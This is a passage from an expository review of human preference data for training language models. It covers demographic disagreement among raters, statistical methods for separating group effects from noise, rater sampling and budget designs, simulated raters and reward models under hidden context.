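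*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this problem is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel tips, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of Meta's open model Llama 3.3. The researchers picked the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

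Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that the World Values Survey has found between people around the world. One is between secular and traditional values, and the other is between self-expression (individual autonomy) and survival (economic and physical security). Each person received a score from 0 to 1 on each contrast. In all five countries, the scores centred on the middle of the scale but varied widely.

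Then 21 language models answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o classified their answers. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of people's scores.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much people vary. Only about 14 of each person's 20 choices bore on these two contrasts, so chance alone would spread out people's scores. Each model's scores were averaged over all the relevant prompts, which reduces chance variation. But chance would not make 21 models lean the same way on both contrasts.

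The models could produce more varied answers when asked. When a model answered a prompt four separate times, at least one answer expressed traditional values 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Instructing the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised those figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

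They also tested whether this affects training. Using PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o play a rater who always chose the answer closer to a particular value, such as tradition, and trained models on those choices. The trained models expressed the value better than the untrained ones only about half the time with PRISM's original answers, close to chance, but about 70–90% of the time with the more varied answers. A diverse rater pool like PRISM's is therefore not enough by itself, because a model can't learn how raters differ if the answers they compare are too alike.

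Zhang and colleagues used the technique to collect the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, whereas PRISM has only one rater per prompt. Researchers can therefore see how people disagree about the same choice.

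### Where groups largely agree

Different groups of raters made similar choices in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* by Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026). A lack of options can't explain the similarity, because raters chose between two opposite courses of action. The 2,262 scenarios were everyday dilemmas, such as whether to book a cheap trip to Iceland before checking one's savings. Ten people from a pool of 550, most of whom lived in the US and UK, judged each scenario. One action in each scenario expressed a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness, and the table shows how often each group favoured that action.

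| Trait | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55+ | England | US | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 51% | 48% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 48% | 51% | 50% | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| Empathy | 47% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 41% | 43% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 43% | 41% | 42% | 42% |

The largest gap is five points, between the youngest and oldest raters on empathy. Gaps this small are good evidence that age, gender and nationality have little effect on what people in these countries generally prefer, such as how much they favor impulsive advice.

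Taubenfeld and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that groups agree about particular dilemmas, because each figure averages over hundreds of scenarios, where opposite differences can cancel out. In DICES, for example, raters' race made no clear difference to ratings overall but a large difference to ratings of the conversation about lynching. Taubenfeld and colleagues also don't break down their results by ethnicity, politics or religion, the traits most likely to matter for contested subjects.

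Individual raters often disagreed, even though the groups' averages were close. The models did not reproduce that disagreement. On dilemmas that split the raters evenly, a typical model recommended the same action more than 90% of the time when asked repeatedly. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time on average, regardless of how divided the raters were. Taubenfeld and colleagues had told the models to commit to one action. That instruction rules out hedging, but it doesn't require all the models to pick the same side. The results support Zhang and colleagues' finding, which used different prompts and a different measure, that models vary less than people do.

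### Which prompts divide groups most

Raters' identity seems to affect ratings most when a conversation touches on race, religion or contested politics, or when a reply could demean or threaten a particular group. The lynching conversation is the clearest case, and it fits the earlier finding that news comments were more likely to mention an identity group when rater pools scored them very differently.

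The severity of a conversation may also affect how much groups differ. In the longer version of their study, Homan and colleagues compared conversations that experts had rated benign with ones they had rated extreme. The estimated chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 20% to 53% among Indigenous raters, but by 11 points among white raters. The study had only ten Indigenous raters, so the size of that difference is very uncertain. A larger study of AI-generated images, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, used 630 raters and found that the differences between groups depended on the type of safety violation. These differences also did not match those found in earlier studies of text.

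Factual questions and everyday advice appear to divide demographic groups less. About 72% of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for information, which may be why ethnicity and politics changed the rankings so little. Age changed them more, perhaps because younger and older people like different styles of answer, though the rankings alone cannot show that.

However, a prompt's topic is an imperfect guide to whether people will prefer different answers. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary requests, and people still chose differently when the answers expressed different values. A developer who can afford ratings from several groups for only some prompts could start with those about race, religion and politics. The developer could then add ordinary prompts for which sensible answers could reflect different values, such as a request for advice after a bereavement but not a request to convert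 miles to kilometres.

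## Separating group differences from individual differences and noise

A developer can be sure that two groups of raters differ on average and still be unable to predict how any one member will rate the next comment. This happens when ratings vary much more within each group than the group averages differ. Some of the variation within groups comes from stable personal outlook, and some comes from carelessness, confusion or a bad mood. To preserve real disagreement, a developer has to separate the differences in outlook from this noise.

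### How a reliable difference can explain 2% of the variance

The regression for testing in-group bias allowed for each comment's severity and each rater's strictness. Statisticians call this kind of regression a mixed-effects model. In its simplest form here, it splits each rating into four parts:

rating = item + group + person + residual

The item part is the comment's severity, the group part is how far the rater's group differs from the overall average, and the person part is the rater's strictness compared with the rest of that group. The residual is everything else, including slips and any particular reaction the rater has to that comment. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects. The group part is a fixed effect, estimated as a single number for each group. Items and people are random effects, so the model treats them as samples from larger populations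 and estimates how much each population varies.

Suppose two equally large groups rate comments from 0 to 4, and their averages are 0.4 points apart. Each group then sits 0.2 from the overall average, which contributes 0.2², or 0.04, to the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The other figures are also invented:

| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.80 | 40% |
| Group | 0.04 | 2% |
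| Person | 0.40 | 20% |
| Residual | 0.76 | 38% |

If 500 people from each group rate the same 20 comments, the standard error of the gap is about 0.04, a tenth of the gap, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But if a developer picks one person at random from each group, the person from the stricter group will be the stricter rater only about 67% of the time.

Knowing a rater's group also hardly improves predictions of their ratings. When the developer knows a comment's severity but nothing about the rater, the typical error is 1.10 points. Knowing the rater's group reduces it to 1.08, while seeing 20 of the rater's earlier ratings reduces it to 0.89. Adding the group to those 20 ratings changes the error only in the fourth decimal place.

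Real datasets show similarly small shares. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) reports that raters' recorded traits explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance in ten datasets of subjective labels, while the same kind of information explained more than 70% in a US election survey. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a mixed-effects analysis of labels on tweets, in which the tweets themselves were the main source of variation and gender had no significant effect.

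A group difference can matter even when it explains a small share of the variance. If the groups are equally large, the gap between Black and white raters on the lynching-tree conversation accounts for only about 12% of the variance in verdicts, yet it reverses the usual majority verdict.

### Leaving out the person

The POPQUORN dataset shows how much a model overstates the certainty of group differences when it has no term for individual raters. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) analysed the dataset's 13,036 offensiveness ratings from 262 people, using a model with a term for each comment but none for each rater. They found significant effects of race, age and being non-binary.

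Maurer and colleagues reran this regression and then added a term for each rater. The estimate for Black raters went from 0.183 points, with a standard error of 0.045, to 0.187, with a standard error of 0.160. The other estimates also barely changed, but their standard errors grew about three and a half times and none stayed significant. With about 50 ratings per person, standard errors would grow by roughly that much if differences in raters' strictness accounted for a quarter of the variation left after allowing for the comments. The groups may well differ, but 262 people are too few to tell, and thousands more ratings from the same people would hardly have helped.

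### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from a group's average. In the toxicity study by Kumar and colleagues, LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to flag a comment than otherwise similar raters, but a developer who assumed that every LGBTQ+ rater is strict would be wrong about many of them.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership improves predictions of individuals' ratings. They took 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from that same study and simplified each to "toxic" or "not toxic". They started with a multi-annotator model, which predicts each rater's label separately. A shared language model converts the comment into numbers, and each rater's own small layer converts those into a predicted label.

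The researchers then inserted a layer for each group between the shared model and the raters' own layers, so that predictions for all women, for example, passed through the same layer. They tried gender, age, education and sexual orientation, one at a time. Extra layers might help just by giving the model more parameters, so they also trained a version with raters shuffled randomly among the groups.

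The scores below are macro F1, which has a maximum of 100 and gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels.

| Raters | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |

None of the differences was significant, and the shuffled groups did about as well as the real ones. The worked example suggests that this is because the raters had supplied 22 labels each on average, and with that many labels from a person, knowing their group adds little. Orlikowski and colleagues likewise suggest that a model trained on someone's labels already picks up the effects of their attitudes and values, and any effects of age or gender.

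The test has limits. It couldn't detect an effect specific to a combination such as young gay men, and the comments were a general mixture rather than ones about the groups being modelled. The language model was also small. For a new rater with no earlier labels, a group average may still be a reasonable first guess. (The developers of jury learning ran a different comparison, removing rater identifiers and keeping group traits.)

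### The same rater, asked twice

The residual mixes raters' views about particular content with their mistakes, which call for opposite treatment. For example, a generally lenient rater may always object to jokes about suicide, while another rater may simply click the wrong button. One rating per person per item can't separate these cases, but having the same person rate the item again can help.

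Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such second ratings in PRISM's scores for chatbot answers and PluriHarms' scores for harmful prompts. They used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points, and the researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15. This was true of 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms and 20% of 683 in PRISM.

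The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because two answers to matching prompts could differ in quality. A check on a wider pool of 43,933 pairs gave 55%. The strictest comparison required the same person, prompt, answer and model, and left 44 inconsistent cases. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time.

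Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real opinion but had to enter a number. They attributed 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot, weighing different considerations each time, and four to misreading or confusion. The remaining case looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These are interpretations, and PRISM's raters may have seen the same reply beside better or worse replies. The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, so the 44 do not show how common inconsistency is.

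PluriHarms examines three pairs of prompts that it treats as having the same meaning. About 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. However, raters as a whole scored the first wording 15 points higher, so some may have seen a real difference in meaning.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether certain kinds of people rate less consistently, which would let a developer screen for them. They divided the variance of each person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores were no more alike within the theme than across themes. In PluriHarms, none of seven traits (race, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion) predicted the ratio at the usual significance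 threshold.

Such traits could predict little, because differences between people made up only about 11% of the remaining variance, compared with about half for differences between themes. The ratio is an imperfect measure of consistency, though, since even a careful person's scores will vary within a theme that contains both mild and severe prompts.

Filtering by this ratio also changes the balance of opinion. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so dropping the other half removes many lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They did not test whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

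### When raters' state changes

Averaging many ratings reduces the effect of random lapses, but not of a change that pushes many raters the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain, such as long exposure to distressing material, may alter what raters reward. For example, strained raters might come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort over ones that suggest practical help.

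If a fraction f of ratings come from people in the altered state, and that state changes the chance of preferring a response by δ, the overall preference rate shifts by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions does not remove this three-point shift.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a 53–47 split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.12. Training can magnify this gap. With a drift penalty of strength 0.1, ideal training multiplies the model's odds of producing the favoured response rather than the other by exp(0.12/0.1), or 3.3.

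Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 and judgements within a cluster correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 48 independent raters.

These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that this happens to people who compare chatbot answers, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. A developer with time-stamped ratings could check whether choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, while controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions. Repeating the same few items at the start, middle and end of sessions would test this more cleanly.

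### Errors hidden among real differences

Annotators' reasons for their labels can help distinguish a mistake from a different reading. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

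When the researchers removed labels that raters had given and later rejected, fewer items still had more than one label. The number fell further when they also removed labels that the other raters rejected. Some apparent differences of opinion were therefore errors. Rejection by others is a reasonable test for a question of logic, but for a question of values it would bring back majority rule.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. The odds that a rater disagreed with the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but the odds that raters later rejected their own label were about a third lower. Raters seemed to stand by their different readings. The higher odds of disagreement partly follow from the method, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels.

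Chew and colleagues also modelled whether a reviewer would accept a given label. The variance was 1.16 for reviewers' general strictness, 0.94 for items, and 0.23 for the match between a particular reviewer and a particular author. They conclude that individual readings describe the task better than a single truth. The figures seem to support this only partly, since items mattered nearly as much as reviewers' strictness and the match between people mattered much less. Four people are also too few to estimate these variances precisely.

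### A procedure for sorting disagreement

A developer can rule out carelessness and confusion before treating disagreement as a difference in values. The quantities in steps 2 and 3 follow Ghafouri and colleagues' recommendations.

1. Include attention checks whose answers do not depend on values, such as a chatbot reply that merely repeats the user's question. Review the work of people who fail them or finish implausibly fast.
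2. Repeat 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. Repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 job. With 20 yes-or-no repeats, someone who agrees with themselves 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 18 points, so this can expose random answering but can't rank ordinary raters.
3. Reword 10–15% of items without changing their meaning, and assign the versions to raters at random. If the verdict changes with the wording, treat the original ratings with caution.
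4. Ask consistent raters who still disagree what they took the question to mean, then clarify the instructions and collect new ratings. "Helpful" might become separate questions about accuracy and completeness, with an "unsure" option. If disagreement shrinks, much of it was probably about the question. The instructions should define terms without dictating verdicts, because a rule that all religious jokes are safe would produce agreement too.
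5. Ask for reasons on contested items, and have raters review their own labels and reasons some weeks later. A label that its author withdraws as a mistake is probably an error.

The remaining disagreement is between people who paid attention, understood the question similarly and stuck to their answers. It is the most likely to reflect different values, although differences in knowledge can produce the same pattern. A mixed-effects model can then estimate how much of it is associated with group membership.

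### The case against preserving all disagreement

A dataset that keeps every disagreement also keeps the answers of careless raters. If a tenth of raters answer yes-or-no questions at random, about 5% of verdicts will be "unsafe" even for a reply that every attentive rater finds safe. With one rating per person, nobody can distinguish that 5% from a small minority with a real objection. A model that predicts each rater's answers separately may also learn to imitate the careless raters.

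The objection is sound, but dropping people who often disagree with the majority is a poor remedy because it also removes people who sincerely hold minority views. Repeated questions avoid this by comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones. Even so, the PluriHarms result shows that a consistency filter can favour one side, so a developer should compare the average ratings and the makeup of the annotator pool before and after filtering.

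Repeating questions also fails to catch raters who misunderstand a question the same way every time, and it penalises people who are genuinely undecided. Chew and colleagues add that raters may agree with one another because they share training or a mental shortcut. Carefully separating real differences from noise could establish that 20 of 100 people consistently find a joke unsafe, but not whether 20 objections are enough to justify stopping a chatbot from telling it.

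## Choosing the raters and the number of ratings

Repeated questions and clear instructions can improve the ratings a developer gets from its raters, but they can't add the views of people who weren't asked. Before collecting ratings, the developer has to decide whom to recruit, how many raters should see each item and what to ask them. These choices have to share a budget, and a twentieth rating of one comment costs as much as the first rating of another.

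### How screening shapes the pool

Developers usually test candidate raters before hiring them. According to the review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the two standard criteria are agreement with other raters and with experts.

To choose raters for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates' answers with their own on two tasks, flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, and looked for at least 75% agreement on each. They also scored candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts, looking for at least 6 out of 7. These cutoffs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice by judgement.

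A cutoff like this can remove most of a group that disagrees with the researchers only slightly more often than others do. Suppose candidates rate 100 test items. Half the candidates agree with the researchers 80% of the time, and the other half agree 70% of the time because they take offence at different things. About 91% of the first group and 16% of the second would pass a strict 75% cutoff, so the second group would make up only 15% of the pool.

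For legal reasons, OpenAI could not correct for this by hiring contractors based on their demographics. Instead, it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about. That question measures confidence, not knowledge or group membership. Of the 19 raters who answered a later survey, about three quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and about 90% had a degree.

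Whether such screening is a mistake depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that raters can play:

- They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Testing agreement with the designers is then exactly right.
- They can provide evidence, either about facts, which may call for experts, or about what a community thinks, which calls for a representative sample or people who know the community well.
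- They can have authority to decide how the system behaves, as a kind of small legislature. They then need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers have to accept their decisions.

Agreement is a poor test of raters who represent a community or decide on its behalf, because their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to record. Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into parts and designing each part for the role its raters play. A developer might screen raters against the designers' answers for questions about company policy, but use only attention checks when asking a public sample what is offensive.

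### Census shares, equal groups and oversampling

A census-share sample includes each group in proportion to its share of the population, as PRISM's UK and US samples roughly did. An equal-groups sample has the same number of people from each group. Oversampling means recruiting more people from a small or affected group than its population share would give, without necessarily making the groups equal in size.

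The table compares the three for an invented population in which a minority makes up 10%. In each case, 1,000 people answer one yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split. The margins of error are in percentage points.

| Design | Majority raters | Minority raters | Margin for the minority | Margin for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census shares | 900 | 100 | ±9.8 | ±3.1 |
| Oversampling | 700 | 300 | ±5.7 | ±3.4 |
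| Equal groups | 500 | 500 | ±4.4 | ±4.0 |

Oversampling is a bargain here. It triples the number of minority raters and barely blurs the overall result.

The last column assumes that the developer weights the answers back to population shares. If the developer trains on the raw ratings instead, the sampling design determines the weights. Equal groups would give each member of the minority nine times the influence of each member of the majority. Sampling by census shares may leave the minority with too little influence to affect the model, and PRISM's all-white panels showed that the overall average can be good while results are worse for people who are not white.

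Groups can also supply equal numbers of ratings without having equal numbers of people. Sap and colleagues planned for Black raters to supply a third of the ratings in their second study, but only 20% of the 173 participants were Black. Those roughly 35 people must have rated about twice as many posts each as the others, and their extra ratings add little evidence about Black raters as a group.

Developers can oversample the people a text affects only if they know who those people are. Goyal and colleagues suggest specialised pools of raters for comments that mention a group, but these pools will miss insults that never name their target.

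### Splitting a budget between items and raters

With money for 1,000 ratings, a developer could have one person rate each of 1,000 comments or 20 people rate each of 50. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, tested which split is better for comparing two AI models.

The researchers built a simulator because no real dataset has hundreds of raters for thousands of items. For each item, it uses a distribution fitted to a real dataset to draw the share of people who would give each possible label. It then draws the same number of labels from human raters, model A and model B. Model A follows the human shares exactly, while model B mixes them with random noise, so A is better by construction. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each setting and checked whether the test detected A's advantage at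 the usual significance threshold. They tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with one to 500 raters per item.

The simulations used five sets of labels: Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, DICES, D3CODE, and two questions about a collection of job-related tweets. The table shows the smallest budget that was enough when noise made up 30% of model B's mixture, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget. Accuracy measures how often a model's most common label matches the raters'. Total variation measures how far the model's shares of each label are from the raters'.

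| Labels | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

An example shows why the two measures favour opposite designs. Suppose 80% of people would call a reply safe, and that model A answers "safe" 80% of the time and model B 62%. With one answer from a person and one from each model, A matches the person 68% of the time and B 57%, so accuracy separates the models. With hundreds of answers from each, the most common label is "safe" for the people and for both models, so both models score 100% and accuracy no longer separates them. Total variation needs those hundreds of answers to distinguish 80% from 62%.

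In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that developers often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are split well. This is right for developers who want to preserve disagreement, but for those who only want to match the majority label, using one or two raters per item and more items mostly worked better in the simulations.

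However, the best splits for total variation are too extreme to copy. Dividing the budgets by the number of raters leaves between one and eight items. That works in the simulator because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item, so almost any item will show it. A real model might handle open insults well and sarcasm badly, and eight comments could easily include no sarcasm. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of error and did not check the results by collecting new data. They also found that, at the same budgets, one to eight raters per item gave the most precise estimates of the models' difference in total variation. So even for that measure, the best split for detecting a difference is not the best for estimating its size.

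The simulator also treats every rating as if it came from a new person. When the same people rate many items, their habits affect their ratings on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that accounting for this raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 for the toxicity data, and from 40 to 100 for DICES on one measure.

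A sensible plan is to choose enough items to cover the kinds of content that matter, then buy as many raters per item as the budget allows. The numbers apply to each group whose views the developer wants to measure separately. Twenty raters from each of five groups on 100 items makes 10,000 ratings, ten times the budget Korn and Welty suggest. These studies concern tests, so they don't determine how to split a training set.

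### Asking what other people would think

A developer who can't recruit a balanced pool of raters can instead ask them how they think other people would judge each item. In two survey experiments, 1,590 Democrats and Republicans judged whether statements were arguments and then reported how they believed others would judge them. The systematic difference between the parties was consistently smaller for their beliefs about others' judgements than for their own judgements. The method needs no minimum number of raters or items, which makes it attractive for small projects.

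A smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean more accurate answers, though, because people may share a mistaken idea of what others think, or one side may be more mistaken than the other. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans gave their own views on six statements about environmentally conscious shopping and estimated the views of a typical member of the other party. Both sides misjudged each other, and Democrats were further off about Republicans than Republicans were about Democrats.

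The wording of the question also changes what the ratings can be used for. Coyne gives "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" as an example of a question used to gather evidence about a community. A gay rater who feels threatened by a comment might correctly answer that most people would not mind it. If the developer records only that answer, the data will omit the rater's own objection, even though the developer recruited the right person. Developers can avoid this by asking for both the rater's own judgement and the expected majority view, but this makes the task longer.

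### Language models as stand-ins for missing raters

An even cheaper option is to have a language model answer as a member of the missing group instead of recruiting raters. In sociodemographic prompting, the developer adds a description such as "a Black woman aged 35 with a college degree" to the prompt and asks how that person would rate the text.

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tried this with 17 models on seven datasets. Adding profiles changed more than 80% of one small model's labels in the most extreme case, and improved accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. But no label changed in every model, so the effect depended heavily on the model. Five of the datasets lacked rater profiles, so they borrowed profiles from the toxicity data, which means gains on those five aren't evidence that a model reproduced the views of the people described.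 When they used toxicity raters' real profiles to predict those raters' individual labels, InstructGPT's accuracy rose only from 43% to 44%.

The model may have had little to learn, since raters' traits explain so little of the variance in subjective labels. The share that traits explain varies widely even among survey questions. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, people's recorded traits explained 61% of the variance in how much they blamed the US president for poor economic conditions, but only 23% of the variance in how well they felt they understood politics.

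More recently, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* whether a profile at least moves a model toward the right group on average. They compared 23 open models with 971 real raters on the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They took the probabilities a model gave to the five points of a rating scale and measured how much probability would have to move, and how far, to match a particular group's ratings.

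When given no rater profile, the models produced ratings closest to those of white and college-educated raters. For models without instruction training, the extra error for Black raters equaled moving more than a third of the probability by one point on the rating scale. The gap was about half as large for models with instruction training. The models were about equally accurate for men and women.

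Adding profiles moved the instruction-trained models closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. The damage was worst for offensiveness ratings, where combining two traits in a profile made it greater. One Reddit comment complained, with swearing, about men who "tell women what they can and can't do with their bodies". Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When asked to answer as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which didn't reflect how divided the women were.

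The evidence about any particular comment is weak, because each text had only about six ratings. The models also had at most 70 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. But larger models in the study showed the same problem, so size alone may not fix it. There is also no standard prompt. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) drew on 47 papers and found that they differed in how they told the model to adopt a role and in how they described the person.

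Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, address the tendency to give each group one opinion. For each survey question and country, their method works as follows:

1. A language model selects the relevant traits from a fixed list of age and gender, education, religion and ethnicity.
2. The method combines those traits into groups and estimates each group's size from public statistics. If 20% of a country is over 60 and 30% has a degree, it assumes that 6% is both, even where older people have fewer degrees. A language model then removes implausible groups.
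3. A language model writes a typical persona for each group and several different perspectives that such a person might hold.
4. A model predicts the answers from each perspective, and the method averages them within each group and then across groups.

On 28,763 combinations of question and country, the method came closer to real survey answers than Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses a separately trained model for each broad community. Its error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower, including on a subset of health and environmental questions. Weighting all groups equally worked slightly better overall than weighting them by population. The method also beat a model trained on real survey answers in three of four comparisons.

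That is progress on estimating public opinion, but a developer can't yet use it to replace raters. The error was still about 0.27 to 0.29, where 0 is a perfect match. Wu and colleagues also tested only opinions on survey questions, such as those about politics and values. Traits may predict these opinions much better than they predict reactions to particular comments or chatbot replies. For now, simulated raters seem most useful for guessing which items might divide people, so that the developer can send those items to real raters.

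### Deciding whose feedback to buy next

A developer can also let a language model guess most ratings and pay people to replace the guesses most likely to be wrong. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose welfare-aware preference acquisition, a rule for choosing which guesses to replace.

A small model first estimates the chance that each person prefers one response to another. The developer can't know how wrong an estimate is without asking the person, so three stronger models make their own estimates. Their average, μ, stands in for the truth, and the expected squared error of the small model's guess p is

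s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the small model gives a 90% chance that someone prefers response A and the stronger models average 40%, s is 0.49. If the stronger models also average 90%, s is 0.09, so the first comparison is the better one to buy.

The rule then considers whose comparison it is. Each person has a score U, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the guesses about them that the developer has not yet replaced. The value of buying one more of their choices is approximately

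value ≈ (s / M) × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

M is the number of comparisons per person and w is the person's weight. The developer chooses ρ. When ρ is 1, the last term has no effect, and lower values favour people whom the guesses represent badly. The procedure buys the most valuable comparison, updates the score of the person who made it, and repeats until the money runs out.

With ρ at −5, a comparison from someone whose U is 0.8 is worth about 1.56 times as much as an equally uncertain one from someone whose U is 0.9. Doubling the second person's weight would reverse the order. Ding and colleagues tested both settings with money for 20% of the comparisons. These are the average scores, out of 100, for their collection of African personas:

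| Feedback bought | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| By the rule, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| By the rule, priority group's weight doubled, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Doubling the priority group's weight helped that group and hurt everyone else only slightly. But when ρ was 1, the same doubling gave over a third of the budget to the group, which made up a tenth of the people.

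The choice of priorities mattered much less after training. In the two regions where the researchers varied the priorities, each average score for the trained models' predictions varied by at most 0.13 points across four settings. Selecting ratings by the rule instead of at random improved those scores by at least 0.37 points. The final model evidently benefited more from informative comparisons than from the choice of whom to favour.

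These experiments used synthetic personas and preferences, and the priority group was a random tenth of the personas, so the results don't show how the rule would treat an actual minority. If the small model and the three stronger ones all err in the same direction about Black raters, for example, their agreement will make s too low, and the rule will spend too little on those raters' feedback. A developer could guard against this by buying some ratings from every group at random and checking the estimated errors against them.

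### The privacy cost of recording traits

Most of these designs require the developer to know raters' ethnicity, religion, politics or sexual orientation. Raters may have good reason not to tell an employer these things, and a leak could harm them. Beck and colleagues saw avoiding collecting such data as an advantage of demographic prompting, but given the later results on minority groups, that advantage doesn't justify using it.

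Anonymity protects raters but limits what the developer can learn. Ouyang and colleagues used a voluntary, anonymous survey, so they could describe the respondents but not compare ratings between groups. Linking survey answers to ratings would have been risky in such a small team. Only one respondent was aged 55 to 64, so a table of ratings by age group would have exposed that person's judgements to any colleague who knew their age.

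A developer can reduce the risk by recording only the traits that the analysis will use, in broad categories, and storing them separately from names. Raters should be able to decline to answer, although those who decline may differ from those who don't. A developer who has enough of a person's earlier ratings may not need that person's traits to predict future ones, but checking whether a model serves one group worse than another requires the traits of at least the people who test it.

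## What a single reward model does when raters disagree

Fitting a single score to conflicting judgements amounts to holding a vote, however carefully a developer recruits raters. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when designers mean to stay neutral. A response can win this vote because many people mildly prefer it, even if it badly fails everyone else.

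### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model does not receive as input. The rater's identity is one example, and the instructions are another if a developer pools ratings from people asked to choose the more helpful response with ratings from people asked to choose the less harmful one.

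When there is hidden context, a reward model fitted in the usual way provably ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is its chance of beating a random rival response when a random rater compares them. The name comes from an election method in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below them.

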